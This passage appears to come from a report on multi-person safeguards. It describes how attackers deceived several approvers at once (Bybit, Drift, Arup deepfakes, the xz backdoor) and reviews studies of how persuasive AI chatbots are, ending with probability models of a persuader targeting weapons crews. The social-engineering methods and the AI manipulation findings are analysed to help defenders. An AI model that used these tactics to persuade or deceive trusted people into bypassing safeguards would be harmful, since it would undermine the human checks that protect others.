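If there were only three serious attempts, a method that works more than half the time could have failed in all of them by chance. The record provides no evidence about persuasion if there were no serious attempts.

Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Hoelstad Dæhli studied the writings and actions of jihadist groups and found that they rarely discussed nuclear tactics. According to Bunn and Sagan, no jihadists are known to have actively recruited a nuclear insider for theft or sabotage. But the groups do understand how insiders can be used. Four insiders allegedly helped attackers kill more than a hundred Afghan soldiers at a base in 2017.

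Foreign governments have recruited or accepted help from people in nuclear posts, but generally to get information. During the Cold War, Christopher Cooke, an Air Force officer on a Titan missile crew, passed secret information about launch codes to the Soviet Union. The personnel reliability program that certified him had failed. But his case did not test the two-person rule, the most important safeguard, because the Soviets wanted to know how American missiles worked and had no interest in having one fired.

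Secrecy makes the count of attempts uncertain in both directions. A nuclear explosion would be impossible to hide, so the record of explosions is reliable. But a launch officer might not report a failed approach, and if he did, the government would probably classify the report. Organizations also forget their own history. Sagan recalled at the CISAC panel that few people at the Livermore weapons laboratory knew about its past insider cases. The nuclear industry routinely shares accident reports across borders, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security incidents.

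Safeguards may also have many successes that nobody sees. If someone thinks about approaching two officers but gives up after deciding that one of them would report it, there is no trace. Occasionally a success does become public. In 2019 federal agents arrested Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant who, prosecutors said, was planning mass violence inspired by right-wing extremism. Schouten thinks the Coast Guard's insider-threat program probably led to the intervention. We can't know whether there are ten other cases for every one like this or none, because an employee who never quite decided to act can't appear in any database. A list of known cases therefore makes safeguards look worse than they are. Counting nuclear disasters instead makes them look well tested against threats they may never have faced.

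The favorable record is also limited to launches and detonations, and other nuclear sabotage is not especially rare. In one study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at American reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. In August 2014, someone at Doel drained the lubricant from a turbine, causing about $200 million of damage. Investigators had not found the culprit by 2018, but that person apparently did not intend to release radiation. The record is good partly because the insiders who got past the safeguards had limited aims.

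Hegghammer and Dæhli thought that the difficulty of recruiting nuclear insiders had deterred terrorists. If they are right, the safeguards are partly responsible for the small number of attempts, so that number is not only a reason to doubt them. A two-person rule that a determined group could beat may still look hard enough from outside to send that group elsewhere.

There are a number of confirmed thefts of weapons-usable nuclear material, mostly from plants where one worker could take a little at a time without anyone noticing. Armed forces count complete nuclear weapons individually, lock and guard them, and let nobody approach them alone, and no theft of one has been confirmed. Weapons are also heavier and harder to sell than a jar of powder, so the safeguards don't fully explain the difference. But it is what one would expect if the safeguards worked, at least against thieves who had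 to recruit each accomplice in person and risk exposure each time.

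## Cases in which several approvers were deceived together

A thief doesn't have to recruit accomplices if honest people will approve the theft by mistake. Suppose a payment needs three approvals. An attacker can try to win over the approvers one at a time, through bribes, threats or arguments, but each of them may refuse or report the attempt. The attacker can instead show all three the same false information about the payment. If they believe it, all three will approve the theft while loyally doing their jobs.

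Adding approvers makes it harder to compromise them one at a time, but does little against joint deception, because the same lie can fool them all (a common-mode failure). However, deceived approvers will usually raise the alarm as soon as they learn the truth, whereas bribed approvers have a reason to keep quiet. Joint deception therefore suits acts that are quick and hard to undo, such as moving money.

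### Three signatures at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its digital currency in a *cold wallet*, a store that normally stays disconnected from the internet. At least three authorized people had to sign each transfer out of it. On February 21, 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, but their signatures gave attackers control of the wallet. The attackers took more than $1.4 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

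The signers at Bybit all relied on one website. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit's staff proposed and reviewed transfers through an outside service called Safe{Wallet}. Attackers had broken into the computer of one of the service's developers and used it to plant malicious code in the website. The site worked normally for other customers. Bybit's signers apparently saw the transfer they intended to make, but they signed a different one.

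The evidence for this account is strong. The security firm Sygnia found the altered code in stored browser files, and someone had removed it from the service two minutes after the theft (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). A second firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusions, according to DL News. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean state hackers. However, the account of what the signers saw is partly inferred from the code, and the early investigations did not establish how the attackers got into the developer's computer.

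The signers also had hardware devices, which can display what a person is signing even if someone has tampered with the computer. According to Communications of the ACM, the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on these devices. Rivas and colleagues think a careful check could have prevented the theft, but they also say that signers would miss the difference because the details appeared in a form that is hard to read and the most important warning sign had also appeared in a legitimate Bybit transaction the month before.

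The US Air Force requires every member of a two-person team to be able to detect a wrong act. By that standard, perhaps none of Bybit's three signers was a qualified approver. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recounts that Bybit's employees realized something was wrong only after the money had moved.

### Two signatures at Drift

The best-documented case of 2026 is the theft from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform. Any two of the five members of its "Security Council" could order major changes with immediate effect. On April 1, attackers used two members' signatures to take control of the platform and withdrew about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes.

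BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) describes how the attackers used misleading requests to get two council members to sign transactions in advance, then held the genuine signatures for days before using them. A change in the council's membership on March 27 invalidated the signatures they had collected, but by March 30 they apparently had two valid ones again. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped the attackers, because members expect unfamiliar administrative requests at such times.

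The attackers had been cultivating Drift's staff for about six months. According to The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’*, Drift's investigation found that people from a supposed trading firm had approached staff at a conference, met them again in several countries and discussed business with them. The firm also deposited $1 million of its own money with Drift. Investigators linked it to a North Korean group that used intermediaries for the meetings. Michael Barnhart, a specialist in North Korean hacking, said that people close to the investigation believed two of the three intermediaries didn't know what they were part of.

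Accounts differ on how the attackers got the signatures. BlockSec, writing two days after the theft and before Drift had published its full findings, concluded that nobody had stolen the members' signing keys. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Pose as Trading Firm to Steal $285M from Drift* reports that the attackers took over staff devices first and then gathered the approvals. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* describes malicious code followed by a trick that led two members to sign unwittingly. With control of the devices, the attackers could have shown the members a false display, as at Bybit, or signed without the members' involvement. The second possibility would make Drift a case of stolen access rather than deceived approvers, but most of the published evidence favors deception.

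In October 2026 attackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, but they don't seem to have deceived a group of approvers. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers got into an engineer's computer through a fake job interview, took over two more devices and used stolen credentials to make an internal service sign the first payments. The US government blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some wallets online so that customers can withdraw money quickly, and that these wallets pay out without a person's approval. The attackers therefore would not have needed to show anyone a false display.

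### Fabricated colleagues at Arup

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message asking for help with a secret transaction. It seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but dropped his doubts after a video conference with people who appeared to be the financial officer and other colleagues. He then sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. The South China Morning Post reports that the transfers went to five bank accounts over a week.

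Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that police said everyone else on the call was fake. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to a legislator, gives the official account but doesn't name the firm. The police believe the fraudsters made the meeting in advance from public video and audio of the real officer. Since it was a recording, the employee did not interact with the person he thought was giving him instructions. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message.

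Arup's employee gave weight to what several colleagues on the call seemed to accept, which would normally be sensible. But one group of fraudsters had produced all the faces, so a larger meeting would have reassured the employee more without providing any more independent opinions. It isn't public whether Arup required a second person to approve such payments, so the case is evidence about false reassurance, not about how well a real second approver would have done.

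The employee discovered the fraud by asking the real headquarters, according to Maginative's *Beware*. He could have done so from the start, but the demand for secrecy gave him a reason not to. Maginative also quotes a police inspector who said that the fraudsters had approached two or three people at the company, only one of whom fell for it. If the others were suspicious, he either didn't hear about it or heard too late.

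The same trick worked again in Hong Kong that May. A fake financial officer spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with an employee of a multinational trading company and told the employee to send almost HK$4 million to a local account. The police again suspected that the fraudsters had used altered public videos.

### A fake chief executive and a fake lawyer

American prosecutors describe a more elaborate version of false reassurance in an indictment they announced on November 5, 2026. They allege that three men and their accomplices targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million, partly by using AI to impersonate real people. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) lists reported losses of nearly $5 million at a Missouri hospital system and about $11.5 million at a British technology company. No court has convicted the men of these charges, and one man's lawyers deny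 them.

In the alleged scheme, a supposed chief executive would tell an employee about a confidential deal and a supposed outside lawyer would then supply the details, each making the other more believable. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October 2024 email that invited an employee of a New York investment bank into such a deal, with a nondisclosure agreement attached and a lawyer to call.

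The fake lawyer had a handwritten script for employees who asked who else had signed the agreement. The lawyer was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. This made checking with a colleague seem disloyal. Brinsa reports that an employee at the investment bank did authorize a payment, but the back office stopped it. The group had allegedly sought about $2.85 million. The employee's consent was not enough because another department could still hold the money, and the fraudsters had apparently not prepared a story for that department.

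Senior people can be deceived too. Fideuram, an Italian private bank, lost nearly €100 million to an AI messaging scam after its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, according to *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Unlike a junior employee, a chairman who receives a strange instruction has few superiors to ask about it, and subordinates may hesitate to question an instruction that really does come from the chairman.

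### Pressure on the maintainer of xz

xz is a free software library for compressing files that is included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In February 2024, a co-maintainer using the name Jia Tan released a version that contained a *backdoor*, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Planting it took more than two years and involved no payment.

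Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, reconstructs how Jia Tan got that position:

- **October 2021:** Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless contribution. More followed, and they still look harmless in retrospect.
- **April and May 2022:** Someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work. Someone called Dennis Ens asked whether another part of the project still had a maintainer.
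- **June 2022:** Collin wrote that he had long-term mental health issues and limited time. Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy, then urged him to hand over part of it. By the end of the month Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.
- **December 2022:** Jia Tan was adding code to the project directly.

The emails, dates and malicious code are public, so these events are well established. Whoever was behind Jia Tan probably also invented Kumar and Ens, but this is an inference. Many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Hans Jansen, another unknown, contributed code in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, and in March 2024 urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the new release. Messages of support then came from more addresses of the same type. Securelist, a security research site, also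 treats the identities as fictitious. This evidence does not show who was involved or how many people there were.

It is less certain that the pressure decided the matter. Collin couldn't keep up with the work alone, and on May 19, before the harshest emails, he had already suggested that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. The emails may only have hurried a decision he was inclined to make anyway. But if the complainers were fake, he was in much the same position as the Arup employee, because one attacker was posing as a community.

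Sharing control made xz less safe than it had been under Collin alone. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). The project went from 1-of-1 to 1-of-2 approval, meaning that either maintainer could approve a change alone, and the attacker, Jia Tan, was one of the two. If each maintainer had needed the other's consent, Jia Tan would at least have had to get the backdoor past Collin.

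The release also had to get past the people who assemble Linux distributions. Debian and Fedora both included it in their test versions. The two organizations had separate staff and volunteers, but they worked from the same release, which the attacker had prepared. When automated tests produced errors in early March, Jia Tan supplied a false explanation and an updated backdoor that no longer caused them. Andres Freund, a developer who had been investigating slow logins, reported the backdoor on March 28, about five weeks after the first malicious release.

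### What could have exposed the deceptions

| Case | Whose consent the attackers needed | What was false | What could have exposed it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | At least three signers | The web page they all used | A readable display on another device | The money was gone |
| Drift | Two of five council members | Probably the description of what they signed | An independent reading of the transactions | The money was gone |
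| Arup | One employee, as far as is known | The colleagues on a video call | A call to headquarters | The employee asked headquarters |
| New York bank (alleged) | An employee and the back office | The chief executive and the lawyer | A call to the real chief executive | The back office stopped the payment |
| xz | One maintainer, then Linux distributors | Probably the identities of a helper and his supporters | Close inspection of the release | An outsider investigated odd behavior |

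Personnel screening would have done little in any of these cases. The Bybit signers and the Arup employee were honest, as far as anyone knows. Collin's case is more awkward for reliability programs because he did what they ask of people and openly reported that he was struggling. A military commander might then have relieved him for a while and found a replacement, which is what the personas were demanding, with a candidate ready.

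A separate channel helps only if the attacker doesn't control it. The Arup employee went from a written message to a video call, which felt like stronger proof, but the fraudsters supplied both. The employee's eventual inquiry exposed the fraud because it reached people the fraudsters had not chosen. Drift's staff had met their contacts face to face, and the $1 million deposit was real, but the meetings could confirm only that the contacts existed, not whom they worked for.

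Whether a check examines the person or the act also matters. Checking the chief financial officer's identity would have been enough to stop the payments at Arup. For xz, an identity check might have shown only that Jia Tan was using a pseudonym, which honest volunteers also do, and two years of useful work would have counted in his favor. At Bybit, the people and the website were both genuine, so only someone who examined the transaction itself could have seen the problem.

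The damage depended most on how much time passed between approval and effect. At Bybit and Drift, the attackers had control as soon as the approvals took effect, and Drift's council had no waiting period like the 30-minute timer that gives other missile crews a chance to object. A new version of xz, however, normally spends weeks in test systems before it reaches most users, and in that time someone with no role in approving it found the backdoor.

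## How well AI systems persuade people

The group that robbed Drift spent about six months cultivating the staff of one company. A chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once for very little money, so its threat to insiders depends largely on how persuasive it is. Researchers have measured how well chatbots change opinions and persuade people to take small actions, such as signing a petition. None of the large experiments has tested whether a chatbot can persuade a trusted person to break a serious rule.

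### Changing opinions

In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each chatted with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across versions of the experiment, they moved an average of 9.4 points further toward the model's side than people who had no such conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

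Chatbots may have more trouble persuading people who already hold strong opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Its advantage was not statistically significant on the topics people felt most strongly about.

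Salvi and colleagues originally also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal information than without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The experiment still suggests that a chatbot can be more persuasive than an ordinary opponent, but it no longer shows that knowing personal details was the reason.

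In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, so participants could lose money by being misled, unlike people who change their opinion about school uniforms. For each question, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion argued in a chat window for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. People chose the wrong answer 46 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35 percent of the time when a human did. These figures overstate how many people were misled, since some would have got the question wrong anyway. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not.

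### Chatbots against expert persuaders

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old models, and early comparisons with humans had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025. According to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), AI was on average about as persuasive as people, but the results varied a great deal with the model, the topic and whether there was a real conversation.

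Newer models do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The top prize in most groups was £1,000. The 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion were not told whether their partner was human.

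| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but they still lost. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

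All of these conversations were in text, between strangers. An officer might give more weight to an old friend's opinion than to many facts from a stranger, and a good salesperson might be more persuasive face to face.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The chatbots beat the debaters mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with the slower AI had just as many turns, so the number of turns doesn't explain the difference. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the experiment the number of claims correlated closely with how much people were persuaded.

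The 2025 experiments tested several other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive:

- **Instructions.** Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible.
- **Training.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one.
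- **Size.** A model built with ten times as much computing power would gain about 1.6 points.
- **Personalization.** Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

The result for training is worrying because an attacker could download a small model and avoid the restrictions that companies put on their own products.

AI systems were less accurate when they were more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78 percent to 62. In the most persuasive setups, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts. It seems more likely that models run out of good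 evidence when they try to produce a lot of it.

In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues report that an AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing the AI to be truthful reduced the increase in belief, and so did correcting the false claims afterwards.

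Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not protect people from persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. A specific warning worked much better than knowing the partner was an AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a manipulative chatbot moved people 15.3 points toward a negative belief, but only 3.3 points when on-screen warnings identified its tactics during the conversation.

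### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again after five to ten months. By then, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

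These results are reassuring about the risk that one chat will lastingly change a person's views, but less so if the persuader needs the person to act only once and can choose when to talk to them.

### Getting people to take small actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked whether a change of opinion leads people to act. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and had chatbots urge them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

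The strategies that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most petition signatures. Telling the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. A persuader who wants an insider to act may therefore do better to find someone who already partly agrees than to convert someone who doesn't.

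Chatbots can also raise money. In the last of their 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. When the researchers offered the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

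Giving a signature or a few pence requires very little of the participant and breaks no rule. Both research teams caution that their results may not apply to higher-stakes decisions.

### Getting a trusted person to break a serious rule

No comparable experiment has tested whether a chatbot can persuade a guard to open a gate or an officer to ignore a safeguard, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow a realistic version. Real cases don't provide this evidence either. The Arup employee who sent millions to fraudsters after a fabricated video call thought he was following instructions, so he was deceived rather than persuaded to break a rule.

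The closest evidence predates chatbots and comes from hospitals. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a man claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade acting on such a call. Twenty-one were about to give the drug when an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give it.

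Both experiments were small, and the caller relied on a doctor's authority instead of an argument. But the results suggest that trusted people can break a serious rule within minutes if the request looks like part of their job. The 1977 result also suggests that knowledge and other people's advice can protect them, though it can't show which mattered more.

### Weeks of conversation

Insiders might be more vulnerable to a chatbot they have talked to for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were warm and tried to build a relationship, while others were cold and formal. With the warmer versions, people scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point measure of sadness when conversations ended,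 and nearly 3 points higher on a measure of reliance that included acting on the AI's advice.

The warm versions became less engaging over the weeks, and the warmest were less appealing than moderately warm ones. These results are about attachment, so they don't show whether an attached user would also be easier to persuade.

A much smaller study gives some reason to think so. Criminals who run romance-baiting scams befriend people online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, both presented as human. One was an AI, and the volunteers trusted it more. They complied with its requests 46 percent of the time and with the human's 18 percent of the time. With so few people, the size of that gap is very uncertain. The study also found that popular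 safety filters caught none of the scam conversations tested, probably because each friendly message looks harmless on its own.

The best test of slow persuasion found little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the secret chatbot and 21 for the open conversation.

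Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The policy may rarely have come up, so people may have heard few of the chatbot's arguments. The experiment is therefore good evidence that users don't simply absorb the opinions of a chatbot they use for other things. We can't infer from it what happens when a chatbot befriends someone for two months and then argues openly for the policy.

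### What AI developers test for

The most detailed account of a developer's own tests is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which offers reasons the person can examine.

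Researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in others they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants could back their choice with a commitment or with money.

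The model changed both beliefs and behavior. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded, so a developer can't judge the danger just by counting those tactics in transcripts. The results also differed between subjects and countries. A test on members of the public discussing their savings may therefore be a poor guide to how military officers would react to an argument about their orders.

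Developers have treated the risk differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would require extra precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories of risk its framework tracks. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users and for how its models behave, but those rules can't restrain an attacker who trains a freely available model. That September Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm.

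### Why insiders might resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than we tend to think. Humans depend on information from others who may want to exploit them, so they evolved to check it. They compare a message with what they already believe, judge the arguments, and consider how competent the speaker is and what he or she stands to gain. When they are unsure, they mostly keep their old opinion. Mercier thinks this is why propaganda, advertising and election campaigns usually have small effects, and work best when they tell people what they already want to hear. People do accept many false rumors, but they seldom act on them when they would lose something by doing so.

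On this view, the experiments measured opinions that people could change with little risk to themselves. A missile officer who tampered with a missile would be going against years of training and risking prison and the condemnation of colleagues. The officer would also have good reason to suspect any stranger who suggested it. Researchers paid people to take part in the experimental conversations, and an officer has no such reason to listen to a stranger.

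Experience outside the laboratory is consistent with this so far. Tadepalli argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology, so if superhuman persuasion worked in practice, we should see it by now, and we don't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that real-world influence will be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. But covert persuasion of a few officers would leave much less public evidence than an attempt to swing an election.

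### Why the experiments might understate the danger

The chatbots in the large experiments talked for about ten minutes with strangers assigned to them, and had at most a few lines of information about each person. A serious attacker could spend months learning about an officer's debts, grievances and doubts, drop unpromising targets, and wait until the officer was having a bad week. Personalization helped slightly in the experiments, but it drew on facts such as age and political party, which are much less useful than knowing that someone has just lost a promotion. An attacker could also test arguments on thousands of other people first.

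Averages also hide differences between people. In the quiz, some participants went along with Claude every time and others only one time in ten. Someone recruiting insiders needs to find only a few officers who are unusually easy to convince.

A persuader can also supply false evidence that an officer's duty requires the harmful act, rather than argue against the officer's interests and duties. The nurses, for example, believed they were carrying out a doctor's orders. Mercier's checks work well when a message conflicts with what someone knows, but less well when it fits what they know, seems to come from a trustworthy source and concerns something they can't independently verify.

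Mercier's argument is a good reason to expect most insiders to refuse a plain request to betray their post. It is a weaker reason to expect that all of them would refuse, or that they would see through a false emergency. Researchers could study both questions without asking anyone to do real harm. A chatbot could get to know volunteers from a bank or a military unit over several weeks, then urge them to break a rule in a realistic training exercise.

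## Testing the safeguards against a persuader with many targets

Suppose a weapons unit has 100 certified people working in 50 fixed pairs, and a persuader approaches all of them. The persuader has a 5 percent chance of getting each person to go along with a harmful act at a moment the persuader chooses. This example is illustrative, because nobody has measured such a rate for trusted people, and the true figure could be far lower.

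The chance that all 100 refuse is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so the persuader wins over at least one person 99.4 percent of the time. Under a two-person rule, one person isn't enough. If partners decide independently, both members of a given pair give in 1 time in 400, and the chance that this happens in at least one of the 50 pairs is

1 − (1 − 0.05²)^50 ≈ 12 percent.

The two-person rule therefore reduces the chance of failure from near certainty to about 1 in 8. This is a large improvement, but a designer who considers one crew at a time would have expected 1 in 400. The overall risk is higher because a persuader who can approach everyone gets 50 chances to succeed.

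The risk is much higher if partners' decisions are correlated. Suppose that when one member of a pair gives in, the other's chance of doing so rises from 5 percent to 50 percent. Both members of a given pair then give in 1 time in 40, and the chance that this happens in at least one pair rises to about 72 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

| Chance of winning over each person | At least one person won over | A fully won pair, partners independent | A fully won pair, partner's chance rises to 50% |
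|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.005% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 12% | 72% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 39% | 92% |

As with a single pair, better selection and training help much less when partners are dependent. Moving from the second row to the first makes it a hundred times rarer for both partners in a pair to be won over if they are independent, but only about nine times rarer if they are dependent.

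Persuading both members of a pair doesn't always lead to disaster. If a persuader won over a Minuteman crew, other crews could still block its launch. But a pair maintaining a warhead may have nobody else watching them.

### Why partners give in together

Friendship is the most obvious cause. An officer who has started to believe a persuader will probably talk to the person beside him on a long shift, and a friend's opinion carries more weight than a stranger's. The persuader can also ask its first recruit to help persuade the second, or to arrange a shared shift, as Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did.

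Partners can also be dependent without influencing each other. Suppose that ten of the 100 people each have a 50 percent chance of giving in and the other 90 have none, so the average is still 5 percent. If each of the ten has a partner who can't be won over, no pair ever gives in. If the ten are paired with one another, at least one of the five pairs gives in 76 percent of the time. A commander who lets people choose their partners may create such pairs by accident, because people often choose friends who think as they do.

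News of a real crisis reaches everyone at once, and a persuader who can wait will wait for one. If the crisis raised each person's chance of giving in from 5 percent to 20 percent for a week, the persuader would have an 87 percent chance of winning over both members of at least one pair, even in a unit of strangers.

A newer cause is a shared AI adviser. Two officers who separately ask the same AI system whether a story is true will probably get the same answer, and each may then take the other's agreement as confirmation. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that military commanders who defer to AI lose practice in judging for themselves. It adds that "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models, removes the differences in thinking that let one person notice what another has missed. The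 paper argues from military theory and does not measure these effects, but Bybit's three signers failed through the same mechanism when they all trusted one web page.

### The double effect of rotation

The IAEA recommends rotating teams to counter complacency, and rotation also breaks up conspiracies. If two partners agree to act together and their 100-person unit then reassigns all pairs at random, they have only a 1 in 99 chance of being paired again.

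But each new pairing is also another chance for two people who were strangers to each other, and whom the persuader won over separately, to end up on the same team. In the example the persuader wins over five people on average. To keep all five apart, the first must get one of the 95 people who refused, out of 99 possible partners. The next must then get one of the 94 remaining refusers out of 97 people, and so on:

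(95/99) × (94/97) × (93/95) × (92/93) ≈ 0.90.

One random pairing puts two of the five together about 10 percent of the time. Over 20 reshuffles, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.90^20, or about 88 percent.

| People won over | Two of them together in one pairing | Two of them together at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 18% |
| 3 | 3% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 88% |
| 10 | 39% | Over 99.9% |

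Suppose that rotation works perfectly and makes partners fully independent. If the persuader may win over more or fewer than five people, there is about a 74 percent chance that 20 reshuffles will produce a pair in which both partners have been won over, compared with 72 percent for fixed pairs of close friends. Against a patient enough persuader, the unit would be about as vulnerable as with fixed pairs, despite the effort of rotating partners.

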